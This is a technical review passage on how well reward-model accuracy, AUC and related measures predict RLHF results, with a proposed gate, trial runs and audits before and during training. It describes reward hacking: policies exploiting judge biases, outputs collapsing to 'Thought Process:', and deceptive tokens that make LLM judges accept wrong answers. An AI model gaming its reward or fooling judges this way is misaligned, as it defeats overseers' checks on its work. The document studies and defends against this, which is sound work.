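A gold reward model may share the faults of the reward models it is used to grade. Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, avoided this problem by having people judge the trained language models. They used each of nine public reward models to select among the same 128,000 responses to 8,000 prompts, then trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of selections with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for blind comparisons of language models, cast 12,190 votes on the nine versions.

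The reward models were tested on two datasets. The first has 16,038 pairs of responses that people had compared on the same website. The second has 2,555 questions from five benchmarks, each with 32 responses marked correct or incorrect. The table shows accuracy on the hard prompts in the first dataset and AUC averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | AUC on correctness | Arena score of the policy |
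|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.682 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.615 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.602 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.619 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.599 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.602 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.547 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.620 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.605 | 1172 |

Training with four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement over the untrained policy, which scored 1178. The arena scores have margins of error of about 10 points either way.

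Frick and colleagues concluded that AUC was the steadier predictor on the correctness benchmarks, because it correlated with the votes even on benchmarks where other measures did not. On the human preferences, accuracy predicted best. In their published figures, the Pearson correlation with the arena score is 0.71 for the accuracies in the table, 0.63 for AUC and 0.60 for average accuracy on the correctness benchmarks, and 0.59 for the average score from best-of-*K* selection on the same benchmarks. With fixed pools, the best-of-*K* score falls by exactly as much as selection regret rises, so its correlation is a second test of selection regret. Nine reward models are far too few to distinguish 0.59 from 0.63.

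How accurately a reward model ranked whole chat models had almost no relation to the training result. Skywork-Gemma-27B ordered the 20 models in the human data almost as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95 on hard prompts, but had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models on individual pairs. Errors on single responses can cancel out when an evaluator averages over thousands of responses, but DPO learns from each chosen pair.

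Accuracy on human preferences can also mislead. On the hard prompts, a simple baseline that favours longer responses scored 59.8 per cent, higher than three of the nine reward models, including OffsetBias-8B, which trained the fourth-best policy. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the arena scores for style, the correlations on the human preferences fell slightly and those on the correctness benchmarks did not change.

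Accuracy in a reward model's worst categories predicted the arena score better than average accuracy did. After the categories were put on a common scale, accuracy near the bottom of each model's range had a correlation of 0.80 with the arena score. The paper's explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. This is plausible, but the benchmark has 12 measures and 12 domains, and some combinations will fit nine results well by luck. Among 40 measures unrelated to the outcome, one would on average reach a correlation of 0.67 or more.

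### When moderate accuracy came out best

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, came closest to the problem of choosing a checkpoint. They saved reward models at many points in training and used them with PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models. The task was to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance (with accuracies from 0.49 to 0.69), factuality (0.64 to 0.77) and completeness (0.44 to 0.70). For every size of T5 and every criterion, a reward model of moderate accuracy produced the best policy.

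Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones keep training balanced. For relevance, the reward model that gave the best training results produced higher and more variable rewards during training than the most accurate one. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a wider spread of scores speeds up learning. For factuality, however, the reward model with the best results produced less variable rewards than the most accurate one, so score spread can't be the whole explanation.

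A simpler explanation is chance, because the study compares the single most accurate checkpoint with the best of all the others. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and training results varied randomly, the most accurate would come first only one time in 20. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed and plot the results as surfaces, without a correlation or error bars. Their judges were also reward models, with accuracies of 70 to 78 per cent, hardly better than the best of the reward models being tested. The study is reasonable evidence that the last few points of accuracy don't guarantee a better policy, but weak evidence that they make it worse.

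### One reward model, four different policies

Shang and colleagues tested whether counting only harmful errors improves prediction. Ranking accuracy on their data requires the preferred response to score above every rejected one. Their *harm-aware accuracy* also passes a prompt if every rejected response scores below the policy's average, because training will generally make such responses less likely anyway:

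$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_k s(x,y_k^-) < \max\big\{s(x,y^+),\,\bar s(x)\big\}\Big]$$

Here *S* is the set of test prompts, *y*<sup>+</sup> is the preferred response, the *y*<sub>k</sub><sup>−</sup> are the rejected responses, and *s̄*(*x*) is the average score of completions sampled from the policy before training. Suppose the policy's average is 1.0 and the preferred response scores 0.2. A rejected response that scores 0.5 counts as an error in ranking accuracy but not in harm-aware accuracy. If it scores 1.4, it counts as an error in both. Harm-aware accuracy takes a modest amount of extra computation, since the evaluator only has to sample and score some completions from each policy.

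They used their 13 reward models to train four small language models, in 156 runs including repeats. The training method was RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares completions of the same prompt. Scores from ArmoRM, a reward model not among the 13, served as the measure of true quality. The harm-aware version usually predicted results better, but no correlation reached 0.4 and some were negative. The table shows Spearman correlations calculated from their published results.

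| Policy | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The first two columns use examples from the data set that supplied the training prompts. The last column uses prompts and responses from RewardBench 2, with ArmoRM's preferences as labels, so it differs from the benchmark's official score. Shang and colleagues attribute its failure to differences between the test prompts and the training prompts.

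Choice regret is closer to what a team would experience. The next table shows how much of the best available improvement a team would have lost with each pick. It includes the middle-ranked of the 13 reward models for comparison.

| Policy | Middle of the 13 | Ranking accuracy's pick | Harm-aware accuracy's pick | RewardBench 2 pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 26% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 18% | 0% | 24% |
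| OLMo-2-1B | 16% | 16% | 22% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Choosing by ranking accuracy gave reward models that came 6th, 10th, 7th and 9th of 13, which is no better than taking the middle one. Choosing by accuracy on RewardBench 2 was worse, and for OLMo it gave the reward model that helped least. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy gave the best reward model for both Llama policies, but it was the same model both times, and that model came 11th for OLMo. The average loss of 6 per cent for harm-aware accuracy, against 16 per cent for ranking accuracy, therefore depends on very few different choices.

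The small reward model InternLM2-1.8B, whose ranking accuracy of 0.828 was the sixth highest, produced the largest improvement for OLMo but the worst result for the other three policies. It lowered Llama-3.2-1B's true quality by 1.9 points, while the best reward model raised it by 0.5. A reward model's ranking accuracy is the same whatever policy it will train, so this measure could not have shown that InternLM2-1.8B was a good choice for OLMo and a bad one for the others.

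Harm-aware accuracy depends on the policy, but it didn't give a clear warning either. With Llama-3.2-1B as the policy, the reward model InternLM2-1.8B had the same harm-aware accuracy as Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, which trained that policy without trouble. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, the two kinds of accuracy hardly differed, probably because this base model has had no chat training and its completions score below almost every response in the test set.

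Giving less weight to responses that the policy is unlikely to write did not consistently help. Shang and colleagues found similar patterns with another set of prompts, with another gold reward model, and with a GPT model judging the trained policies.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models produce an explanation with each verdict, which can reveal problems that the label alone does not show. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the comforting reply to the clinical one, but the reason it gives is the comforting reply's bullet points, so a policy trained on that judgement might learn to write lists.

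Two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. Each provided the reward for PPO training of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but average performance on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were based on the wrong reason, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

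This led to a stricter measure, the share of pairs for which the reward model gets both the verdict and the reason right. Gemini-3-Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and judged whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive difference. On a sample of 53 cases, its judgements agreed well with human annotators' judgements. Lai and colleagues then computed the Pearson correlation between each measure and the trained policy's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation.

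Their results are consistent with a comparison of seven reward models. The last two columns below use the published averages for all of these models except RRM-32B.

| Benchmark | Verdict only | Verdict and reason | Verdict only, without RRM-32B | Verdict and reason, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE (human preferences) | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

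Ordinary accuracy did poorly mostly because of one reward model, RRM-32B. The result still matters, because a team would want to catch a reward model like this, and checking its reasons would have caught it. But one failure can't show how often the check would work. Two of the seven reward models had been trained to give the right reasons, and they produced the best policies at their respective sizes, though that training may have improved them in other ways too.

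The two measures moved in opposite directions in one comparison. Training Qwen3-14B only to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent but lowered the stricter score from 44.5 to 40.1. The resulting policy averaged 59.4, compared with 59.1 before, so the drop in the stricter score caused no visible harm. The method also requires a reward model that writes out its reasons, which most models with a numerical output layer do not.

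### Benchmarks that report better agreement

Lai and colleagues report that Malik and colleagues found strong agreement between RewardBench 2 scores and performance in best-of-*n* selection, but that benchmark scores often failed to predict how well the policy performed after reinforcement learning. This fits the gap between best-of-*n* and PPO in the 2024 simulation, and makes it less surprising that RewardBench 2 accuracy was a poor predictor under policy-gradient training.

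*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports better agreement for both uses on a narrower task. Each prompt is a question from a particular user, with a list of points that user cares about. Gemini-3-Flash wrote a preferred response that covers these points and a rejected response designed to avoid them. Human annotators gave the preferred responses 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for covering the points and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. Scores for general quality differed much less, at 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred responses and 4.3 to 4.7 for the rejected ones.

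In the main test, the reward models did not receive the user's history, and the best one reached 75.9 per cent accuracy in its best subject area. To check whether accuracy predicts output quality, Ma and colleagues used the reward models for best-of-*n* selection and PPO, graded the output against each user's own points, and compared the resulting ranking of the models with their ranking by accuracy. They report a markedly higher correlation than earlier benchmarks for personalised reward models.

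Part of this agreement comes from the design, because the same lists of points are used to judge both the responses in the benchmark and the policies after training. This puts benchmarks built on other criteria at a disadvantage. Sharing the criteria is still a sensible way to build a test for a known purpose. Ma and colleagues criticise earlier validations for relying on unrelated question sets or general-purpose judges, which may not measure what the reward model was meant to improve.

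### Why the results differ

The table lists the correlations between ordinary ranking accuracy and training results. The intervals are approximate and treat each reward model as one independent observation.

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | True quality | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-*n* | Gold reward model | 0.75 (0.23 to 0.94) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Gold reward model | 0.61 (−0.03 to 0.90) |
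| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.71 (0.08 to 0.93) |
| Shang and colleagues, Qwen3 | 13 | RLOO | Gold reward model | 0.34 (−0.26 to 0.75) |
| Shang and colleagues, OLMo | 13 | RLOO | Gold reward model | −0.21 (−0.68 to 0.39) |
| Lai and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | 7 | PPO | Eight benchmarks | 0.37 (−0.53 to 0.88) |

The optimisation method probably explains some of the variation. Best-of-*n* selection and DPO both use the reward model to choose among completions from a fixed policy, which is close to what an accuracy test measures. PPO and RLOO keep generating new completions and also depend on the gaps between scores. Two of the three highest correlations are for best-of-*n* selection and DPO, which fits this explanation, but the third is for PPO.

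The results also depend on how each study measured true quality. In Wen and colleagues' simulation, the gold model and the tested models came from the same base model and the same data, apart from the flipped labels, so their disagreements were fairly simple. The 13 reward models in Shang and colleagues' study came from different developers and could differ from ArmoRM in many ways, including ways that a policy can exploit. Human votes are closer to what designers want, but Frick and colleagues used them only to judge policies trained with DPO. None of these studies had people judge policies trained with policy-gradient methods.

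A third difference is how much the reward models varied. If accuracy has a correlation *r* with the result across a broad range of reward models, and a study includes only a narrow range with *u* times the standard deviation, the correlation it should expect is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

A narrow range of accuracies among the reward models compared can weaken the correlation between accuracy and training results. If the relation is linear with equal scatter throughout, a correlation of 0.75 would fall to 0.49 if the spread of accuracies were halved, and to 0.32 if it were 30 per cent of the original. The accuracies in the study by Shang and colleagues ran only from 0.78 to 0.86, and those of Lai and colleagues on HelpSteer3 from 0.73 to 0.76. Late checkpoints from one training run are likely to be at least as similar, so a team choosing among them should expect the lower correlations.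 A narrow range can't reverse a correlation, so it doesn't explain the correlation of −0.9 for OLMo on RewardBench 2.

The intervals in the table are so wide that most of the results are compatible with one another. They may still be too narrow, because several reward models in each study share a developer, a base model or training data. For example, six of the 13 reward models that Shang and colleagues tested belong to a single family. Comparing two measures on the same reward models is somewhat more precise than comparing two studies, but with only ten or 13 reward models, a lead of 0.05 is no reason to prefer one measure over the other.

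Researchers have tested AUC and selection regret much less than accuracy. Of these studies, only the one with human votes reports a result for AUC. That study and the simulation both include selection regret, but under other names. Shang, Lai, Chen and their colleagues compared only forms of accuracy. Testing more reward models would help more than adding measures. Estimating a correlation of 0.5 to within about 0.1 would take around 220 reward models, each with its own training run.

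## Using a few measures as a gate before training

A *gate* is a set of tests that a reward model must pass before a team uses it to train a policy. It only has to reject checkpoints that would waste a training run or make the policy worse, not find the best of 90.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, explains why approving a verifier for training requires stronger evidence than using it to rank. Average accuracy and calibration are enough for ranking existing candidates, because nobody produced those candidates to fool the verifier. In training, the policy searches for high scores, so one rare kind of bad behaviour with a high score can make the verifier unusable. The survey therefore requires a training reward to have "no exploitable region", which ranking accuracy, AUC and selection regret on a fixed pool don't test for.

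### The case for a gate

Testing takes little compute compared with training. Scoring 500 prompts with 16 completions each takes 720,000 scores for 90 reward models. A GRPO run with 512 completions per step needs about as many scores in 1,400 steps, and it also has to generate the completions and update the policy. Grading the pool may take more work than scoring it, but the team only has to do it once.

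Some serious faults are also easy to find. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave language-model judges answers containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 per cent of these empty answers, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 per cent and GPT-4o 14.6 per cent. When researchers trained a policy on a judge with this fault, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A few hundred test answers would have exposed the fault before training.

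Setting thresholds in advance also limits wishful thinking. With the same set of scores, a different checkpoint can come first on each of three measures, so a team that chooses the measure after seeing the results can often find one on which its preferred checkpoint wins.

### The case against a gate

One argument against using static measures as a gate is that they have predicted training results poorly, with some correlations close to zero or negative. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used several checkpoints of a judge with 4 billion parameters to train policies on 40,000 prompts, and the most accurate checkpoint did not produce the best policy. Supporters can reply that a gate only needs to remove poor reward models and doesn't have to rank the good ones.

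Rare errors are harder to catch. Suppose the policy writes a certain kind of bad but high-scoring completion once in 100,000 samples. A pool of 8,000 completions has a 92 per cent chance of containing none. A training run with 512 completions per step would produce about five on average in 1,000 steps, and each one would make the next more likely.

The best reply is to search for such completions deliberately, but a search may find too many. Gupta and Joshi describe a search for deceptive tokens in the judges' own output distributions, which pushed false positive rates above 90 per cent for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and data set. A gate that required no exploitable errors would probably reject every judge. With tokens that a policy might realistically add, the rates were 27.5 to 58 per cent for Llama-based judges and at most 23 per cent for Qwen and Gemma judges. A workable gate has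 to concentrate on errors that the policy could plausibly reach, although nobody can know exactly which errors those are.

A gate also gives developers a reason to tune reward models to its tests. In another experiment in the review, researchers fine-tuned judges on known deceptive tokens. This reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judges. Yet a new search found tokens that the improved judges accepted 8.75 to 31 per cent of the time. Tuning had improved the judges, but a test with the old tokens would have exaggerated how much. A team can reduce this problem by making new test cases for each decision, though results from different rounds will then be harder to compare.

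### Rejecting and ranking

A measure too weak to rank reward models might still be useful for rejecting the worst ones. The table compares these two uses, assuming that the measure and the training result follow a joint normal distribution. The second column shows how much of the possible gain over a random pick a team gets by choosing the reward model that scores highest on the measure. The third shows how many of the worst tenth the team removes by rejecting the lowest-scoring quarter.

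| Correlation | Gain kept by choosing the highest | Worst tenth removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 44% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 59% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 81% |

With a correlation of 0.30, rejecting a quarter of the reward models would still keep more than half of the worst ones. A weak correlation is therefore a poor basis for either use. Rejection is easier to justify when a test detects a specific fault, such as accepting empty answers, or when the difference in accuracy is large.

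There is some evidence that large differences in accuracy matter. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate left the policy worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. A test with 1,000 independent verdicts can easily distinguish 81 from 92 per cent. But these thresholds come from a single study and are for accuracy on individual verdicts, so a team can't apply them to pairwise accuracy.

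The evidence for using these measures to rank reward models finely is much weaker. Gupta and Joshi also cite xVerify, a verifier that is far more accurate than the standard rule checker Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another study, a judge that worked through a checklist trained better policies than specialised reward models with higher benchmark accuracy. Malik and colleagues found that results after PPO dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts. When the starting models differed, top scorers on RewardBench 2 often didn't help. A team can check for both mismatches without scoring any completions.

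A measure can correlate strongly with reward model quality and still be unreliable for picking the best models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared language models as starting points for reward models. Many standard benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the quality of the resulting reward models, but the models that scored highest on those benchmarks overlapped little with the ones that produced the best reward models.

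A measure needs less accuracy to shortlist candidates than to pick the best one. In simulated robot tasks with 12 checkpoints per run, Kim and colleagues' measure ranked the best checkpoint first only 44 per cent of the time, but in the top five 95 per cent of the time. Random choice would give 8 and 42 per cent. None of the language-model studies that tried several reward models on one policy ran a comparable test, so a shortlist of five may be too short for language models.

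### A gate that stopped a training run

*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) gives a small example of a failed gate. The method accepts each proposed policy update, sends it for a second opinion or drops it. In a preliminary test, the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B attempted 32 mathematics questions and estimated the probability that each of its answers was correct. With a limit of 256 tokens, it finished 22 answers, of which 10 were correct.

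The estimates had an AUC of 0.708, so they ordered 85 of the 120 pairs correctly. But their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.370. This was worse than the 0.248 from giving every answer the same probability of 10/22. With a pass mark of 0.5, the model judged 12 of the 22 answers correctly, no better than rejecting them all. Hu and colleagues recorded the test as failed and did not train on the model's estimates.

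Stopping was reasonable, although the Brier score alone was not a good reason. After Hu and colleagues rescaled the estimates using separate data, the Brier score improved to 0.220 and the AUC stayed the same. Best-of-*n* selection depends only on the order of the estimates. The AUC gave little support for training either. With 22 answers, its standard error is about 0.11, so the result is compatible with guessing. The answers were also to different questions, so some of the apparent skill could come from recognising easy questions. An independent verifier did better on the same answers, with an AUC of 0.847 and a Brier score of 0.168.

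### How precise the measures are

If a reward model orders 75 per cent of *N* independent pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{N}}$$

For a ranking accuracy of 75 per cent measured on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 72.3 to 77.7 per cent. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the standard error.

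Real test sets contain several results per prompt, and these are not independent. With *m* results per prompt and an intraclass correlation of ρ, *N* results are equivalent to about *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With eight results per prompt and a correlation of 0.53, the value measured for rule-checker failures, 1,000 results are equivalent to 212 independent ones, and the standard error at 75 per cent accuracy rises from 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

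*Resampling by prompt* accounts for this without a formula. From a test set of 500 prompts, the evaluator draws 500 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the completions of each prompt together. They recompute the measure on this set and repeat the whole process several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the results. The method works equally well for accuracy, AUC and selection regret.

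To compare two checkpoints, the evaluator should test both on the same pairs. Suppose checkpoint B gets 77 per cent of 1,000 independent pairs right and checkpoint A gets 75 per cent. On separate test sets, the 2-point difference would have a standard error of 1.9 points and mean very little. On the same pairs, only the cases where the checkpoints disagree affect the difference. If only B is right on 40 pairs and only A is right on 20, the standard error is

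$$\frac{\sqrt{60-20^2/1000}}{1000} = 0.0077$$

or 0.8 points, and the 95 per cent interval for B's lead is 0.5 to 3.5 points. With several pairs per prompt, the evaluator would resample prompts and recompute the difference each time.

### Why the best checkpoint looks too good

Suppose all 90 checkpoints have a true accuracy of 75 per cent. If each is tested on its own set of 1,000 pairs, the highest result will average about 78.4 per cent by luck. With a pass mark of 78 per cent, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one checkpoint will pass. Testing all of them on the same pairs reduces this overestimate because their errors overlap. If any two checkpoints disagree on 6 per cent of pairs, the best will look about 1.4 points better than it is.

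Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this bias in 75 training runs of language models. They split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint of the run on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to pick it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, and the interval for that second difference (−0.22 to 0.34) includes zero.

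In 60 mathematics runs, increasing the number of validation examples from 32 to about 310 improved the chosen checkpoint by 0.32 points. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers was 0.71 points better than choosing by validation loss. But selection gained only 0.01 points over keeping the last checkpoint, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35, so the runs did not show that it was worthwhile. These were language models trained on worked examples, and reward-model checkpoints may differ more from one another. A team can still apply the same two checks by testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts and comparing it with a simple default such as the last checkpoint.

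A formal guarantee needs far more data. Hu and colleagues use a bound that passes an update rule only if the share of its accepted updates pointing in the wrong direction is provably below a limit. In their main experiment the limit was 8 per cent. The rule accepted 41.25 per cent of updates, and 6.97 per cent of those were wrong. The bound needs about 113,000 records to certify that result with 95 per cent confidence, even for a single rule chosen in advance. The paper lists 512 calibration examples, so it is unclear how the rule could have passed.

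### One gate, step by step

No published study has tested the whole gate below. The middle column lists the parts taken from published work, and the right-hand column lists proposals to fill the gaps. The numbers in the right-hand column are examples that a team would need to adapt to its task.

| Step | From published work | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the rules | Fix thresholds before seeing the labels, and accept nothing if no candidate passes (Hu and colleagues) | Also fix *n*, the pass mark and the treatment of ties |
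| 2. Build the pools | Use prompts like those in training (Shang and colleagues) and the policy's own completions (Gupta and Joshi) | 500 prompts with 16 completions each, half of them sealed until the final decision |
| 3. Add hard wrong answers | Search for wrong answers that the verifier accepts (Wan and colleagues) | Include subtle mistakes and stored failures from earlier policies, and report each group separately |
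| 4. Test within-prompt accuracy | Report the number of labels and how often annotators agree (Wan and colleagues) | The whole interval must be above the accuracy of a simple rule, such as preferring the longer answer |
| 5. Test false positives | Report them separately from false negatives, at the settings used in training (Gupta and Joshi) | No more than 1% of empty or formulaic answers accepted |
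| 6. Test selection regret | None | Use the *n* planned for training or selection, and limit the share of prompts with a large loss |
| 7. Check score spread | None as a test before training | Reject if most prompts have almost no difference between scores |

A verifier has a pass mark, so its false positives are easy to count. GRPO compares each reward model score with the average for the prompt instead of a pass mark. An incorrect completion that scores above that average has a positive advantage, so training will make it more likely. The team can count these completions as the equivalent of false positives, especially among the hard wrong answers.

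Step 5 also determines how many test answers the team needs. Even if the reward model accepts none of 300 formulaic answers, its true acceptance rate for such answers could be as high as 1 per cent. The 300 answers should cover many different tricks, because 300 variations on one phrase would test only that phrase.

Step 7 can reject a reward model, but a good result there shouldn't make up for a poor one elsewhere, because a large spread is no evidence that the scores are right.

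For the same reason, vetoes are preferable to a weighted total. Suppose one reward model scores 0.92 for accuracy, 0.95 for the share of the best-of-*n* gain it keeps, and 0.40 for rejecting empty answers, while another scores 0.74, 0.50 and 0.99. With equal weights, the first averages 0.76 and the second 0.74, so the first would rank higher even though it accepts 60 per cent of empty answers. A veto on empty answers would rule it out regardless of its other scores.

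Each added veto makes the gate more likely to reject a fit reward model. If each of four tests wrongly rejects a fit model 5 per cent of the time, and these mistakes are independent, the gate will reject about 19 per cent of fit models. A team should keep the number of vetoes small and collect more labels when an interval includes the threshold. For a fault that could cause real harm, it is safer to treat an uncertain result as a failure until the new labels arrive.

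### Trial runs for the survivors

A short training run tests things that a fixed pool can't, such as how the policy responds to the scores. If five reward models pass the gate and each trains two policies with different random seeds, the team needs ten runs. *Glasseek* reports 1,536 GPU-hours per 100 steps, so ten 100-step runs would take 15,360 GPU-hours. One run of that length for each of 90 candidates would take about 138,000.

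The team must compare these runs on true quality, because the training reward can be misleading. *CircuitLens* (2026), which compared ways of choosing training problems, found a correlation of −0.18 between the training reward and later test accuracy. The method with the lowest reward, 0.265, had the best result on GSM8K. Harder training problems could explain much of this, since they lower the reward without making the policy worse. Comparing rewards is even less meaningful when the runs use different reward models, because their scores have different scales.

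Trial runs also need a control, because some Qwen models improve on mathematics tests even when trained with random rewards. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the reward model works. Gupta and Joshi recommend including runs with random rewards and runs with rewards for format alone. If training with the new reward model barely beats these controls, the team has little reason to use it.

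The length of the trial can change which reward model looks better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tested a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. After the judge received extra training, a policy trained on it reached a peak rating of 803, but by step 460 the policy had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained on the original judge. A trial that ended near the peak would have favoured the judge with extra training, and a team that saves the policy regularly and keeps the best version might still prefer it.

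Short trials are also likely to miss exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that deliberately gave judges eight biases. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, so a 50-step trial would have missed all six. Extending the ten trials to 500 steps would take about 77,000 GPU-hours at the same rate, more than half the compute needed to give all 90 candidates a short run. It makes more sense to use short trials to check that the policy improves, and to look for exploitation during the main run.

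### Audits during training

Wan and colleagues propose scoring saved policies twice, once with the training verifier and once with a panel of verifiers that played no part in training. They then compare the two gains:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}}$$

If the average score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 under the training verifier but only from 0.40 to 0.52 under the panel, the ratio is 0.12/0.30, or 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the gain is as large under the panel as under the training verifier. A negative ratio means the policy's score fell under the panel while it rose under the training verifier. When the training gain is small, the ratio is unstable, so Wan and colleagues advise reporting both gains as well.

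A panel may share the training verifier's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges provided only about as much independent information as two. In another study, policies trained on reasoning judges also learned to fool the separate judge that researchers used as the standard of truth. Some of the audit should therefore use answer keys or human labels. At each audit, the team would label new completions, measure false positives again, and pause training if they exceeded the limit set at the start. Auditing every 50 steps would catch most of the exploited biases in the eight-bias experiment fairly soon after they appeared, if the audit recognised them.

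A sudden fall in the spread of reward scores is another warning sign. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes PPO runs in which the average reward kept rising while its standard deviation eventually dropped sharply. This can mean the policy keeps writing nearly identical sentences that score highly. The researchers kept a policy from before the drop. Spread can also fall because every answer has become good, so a team needs to read some of the outputs to tell which has happened.

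### How published projects made their choices

Some projects have described how they dealt with reward errors, but they mostly discuss data or policy checkpoints and don't describe a gate. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that adding 5 million prompts in a trial run of PPO training brought no improvement. *Reward hacking*, in which the policy gains reward without doing the task better, was more frequent and more severe on prompts with higher reward scores. To avoid this limit of the reward model, the developers selected training prompts with lower scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects.

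*PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, saved a policy checkpoint after every training step and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a separate set of 100 examples per subject. This fixed rule prevented anyone from picking a favourite by hand. But the judge that supplied the training reward also graded these examples, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge would have scored well in the selection too.

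### What to report

Others can judge a team's decision only if they know how the team tested the reward model. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training with verifiers, and the table lists its main items.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Version, settings and method of extracting answers, with the grader used for final evaluation listed separately |
| Verifier errors | Both error rates (or *J* and its margin of error), measured on completions that the policy wrote before and after training; results of adversarial tests |
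| Training | True reward beside the training reward; the final and best checkpoints; variation between random seeds |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; controls with random and format rewards; benchmarks newer than the model |
| Training without labels | Accuracy of the rewards against true answers |
| Data | Checked reference answers, and the verifier's verdicts and code |

The gate would provide the first two rows, except for the errors at the end of training, which need a later audit. Wan and colleagues suggest a similar list of nine measures for robot verifiers. Six of them, including calibration and the number of independent trials, apply to scores used for selection. The other three apply to scores used in training: the share of the gain that a separate panel confirms, the change in error during training, and the false positives found by a deliberate search. They note that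 robotics researchers have not yet run such a search on a learned verifier.

Neither list includes a pass mark, and the results reported so far would be a narrow basis for setting one. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters.
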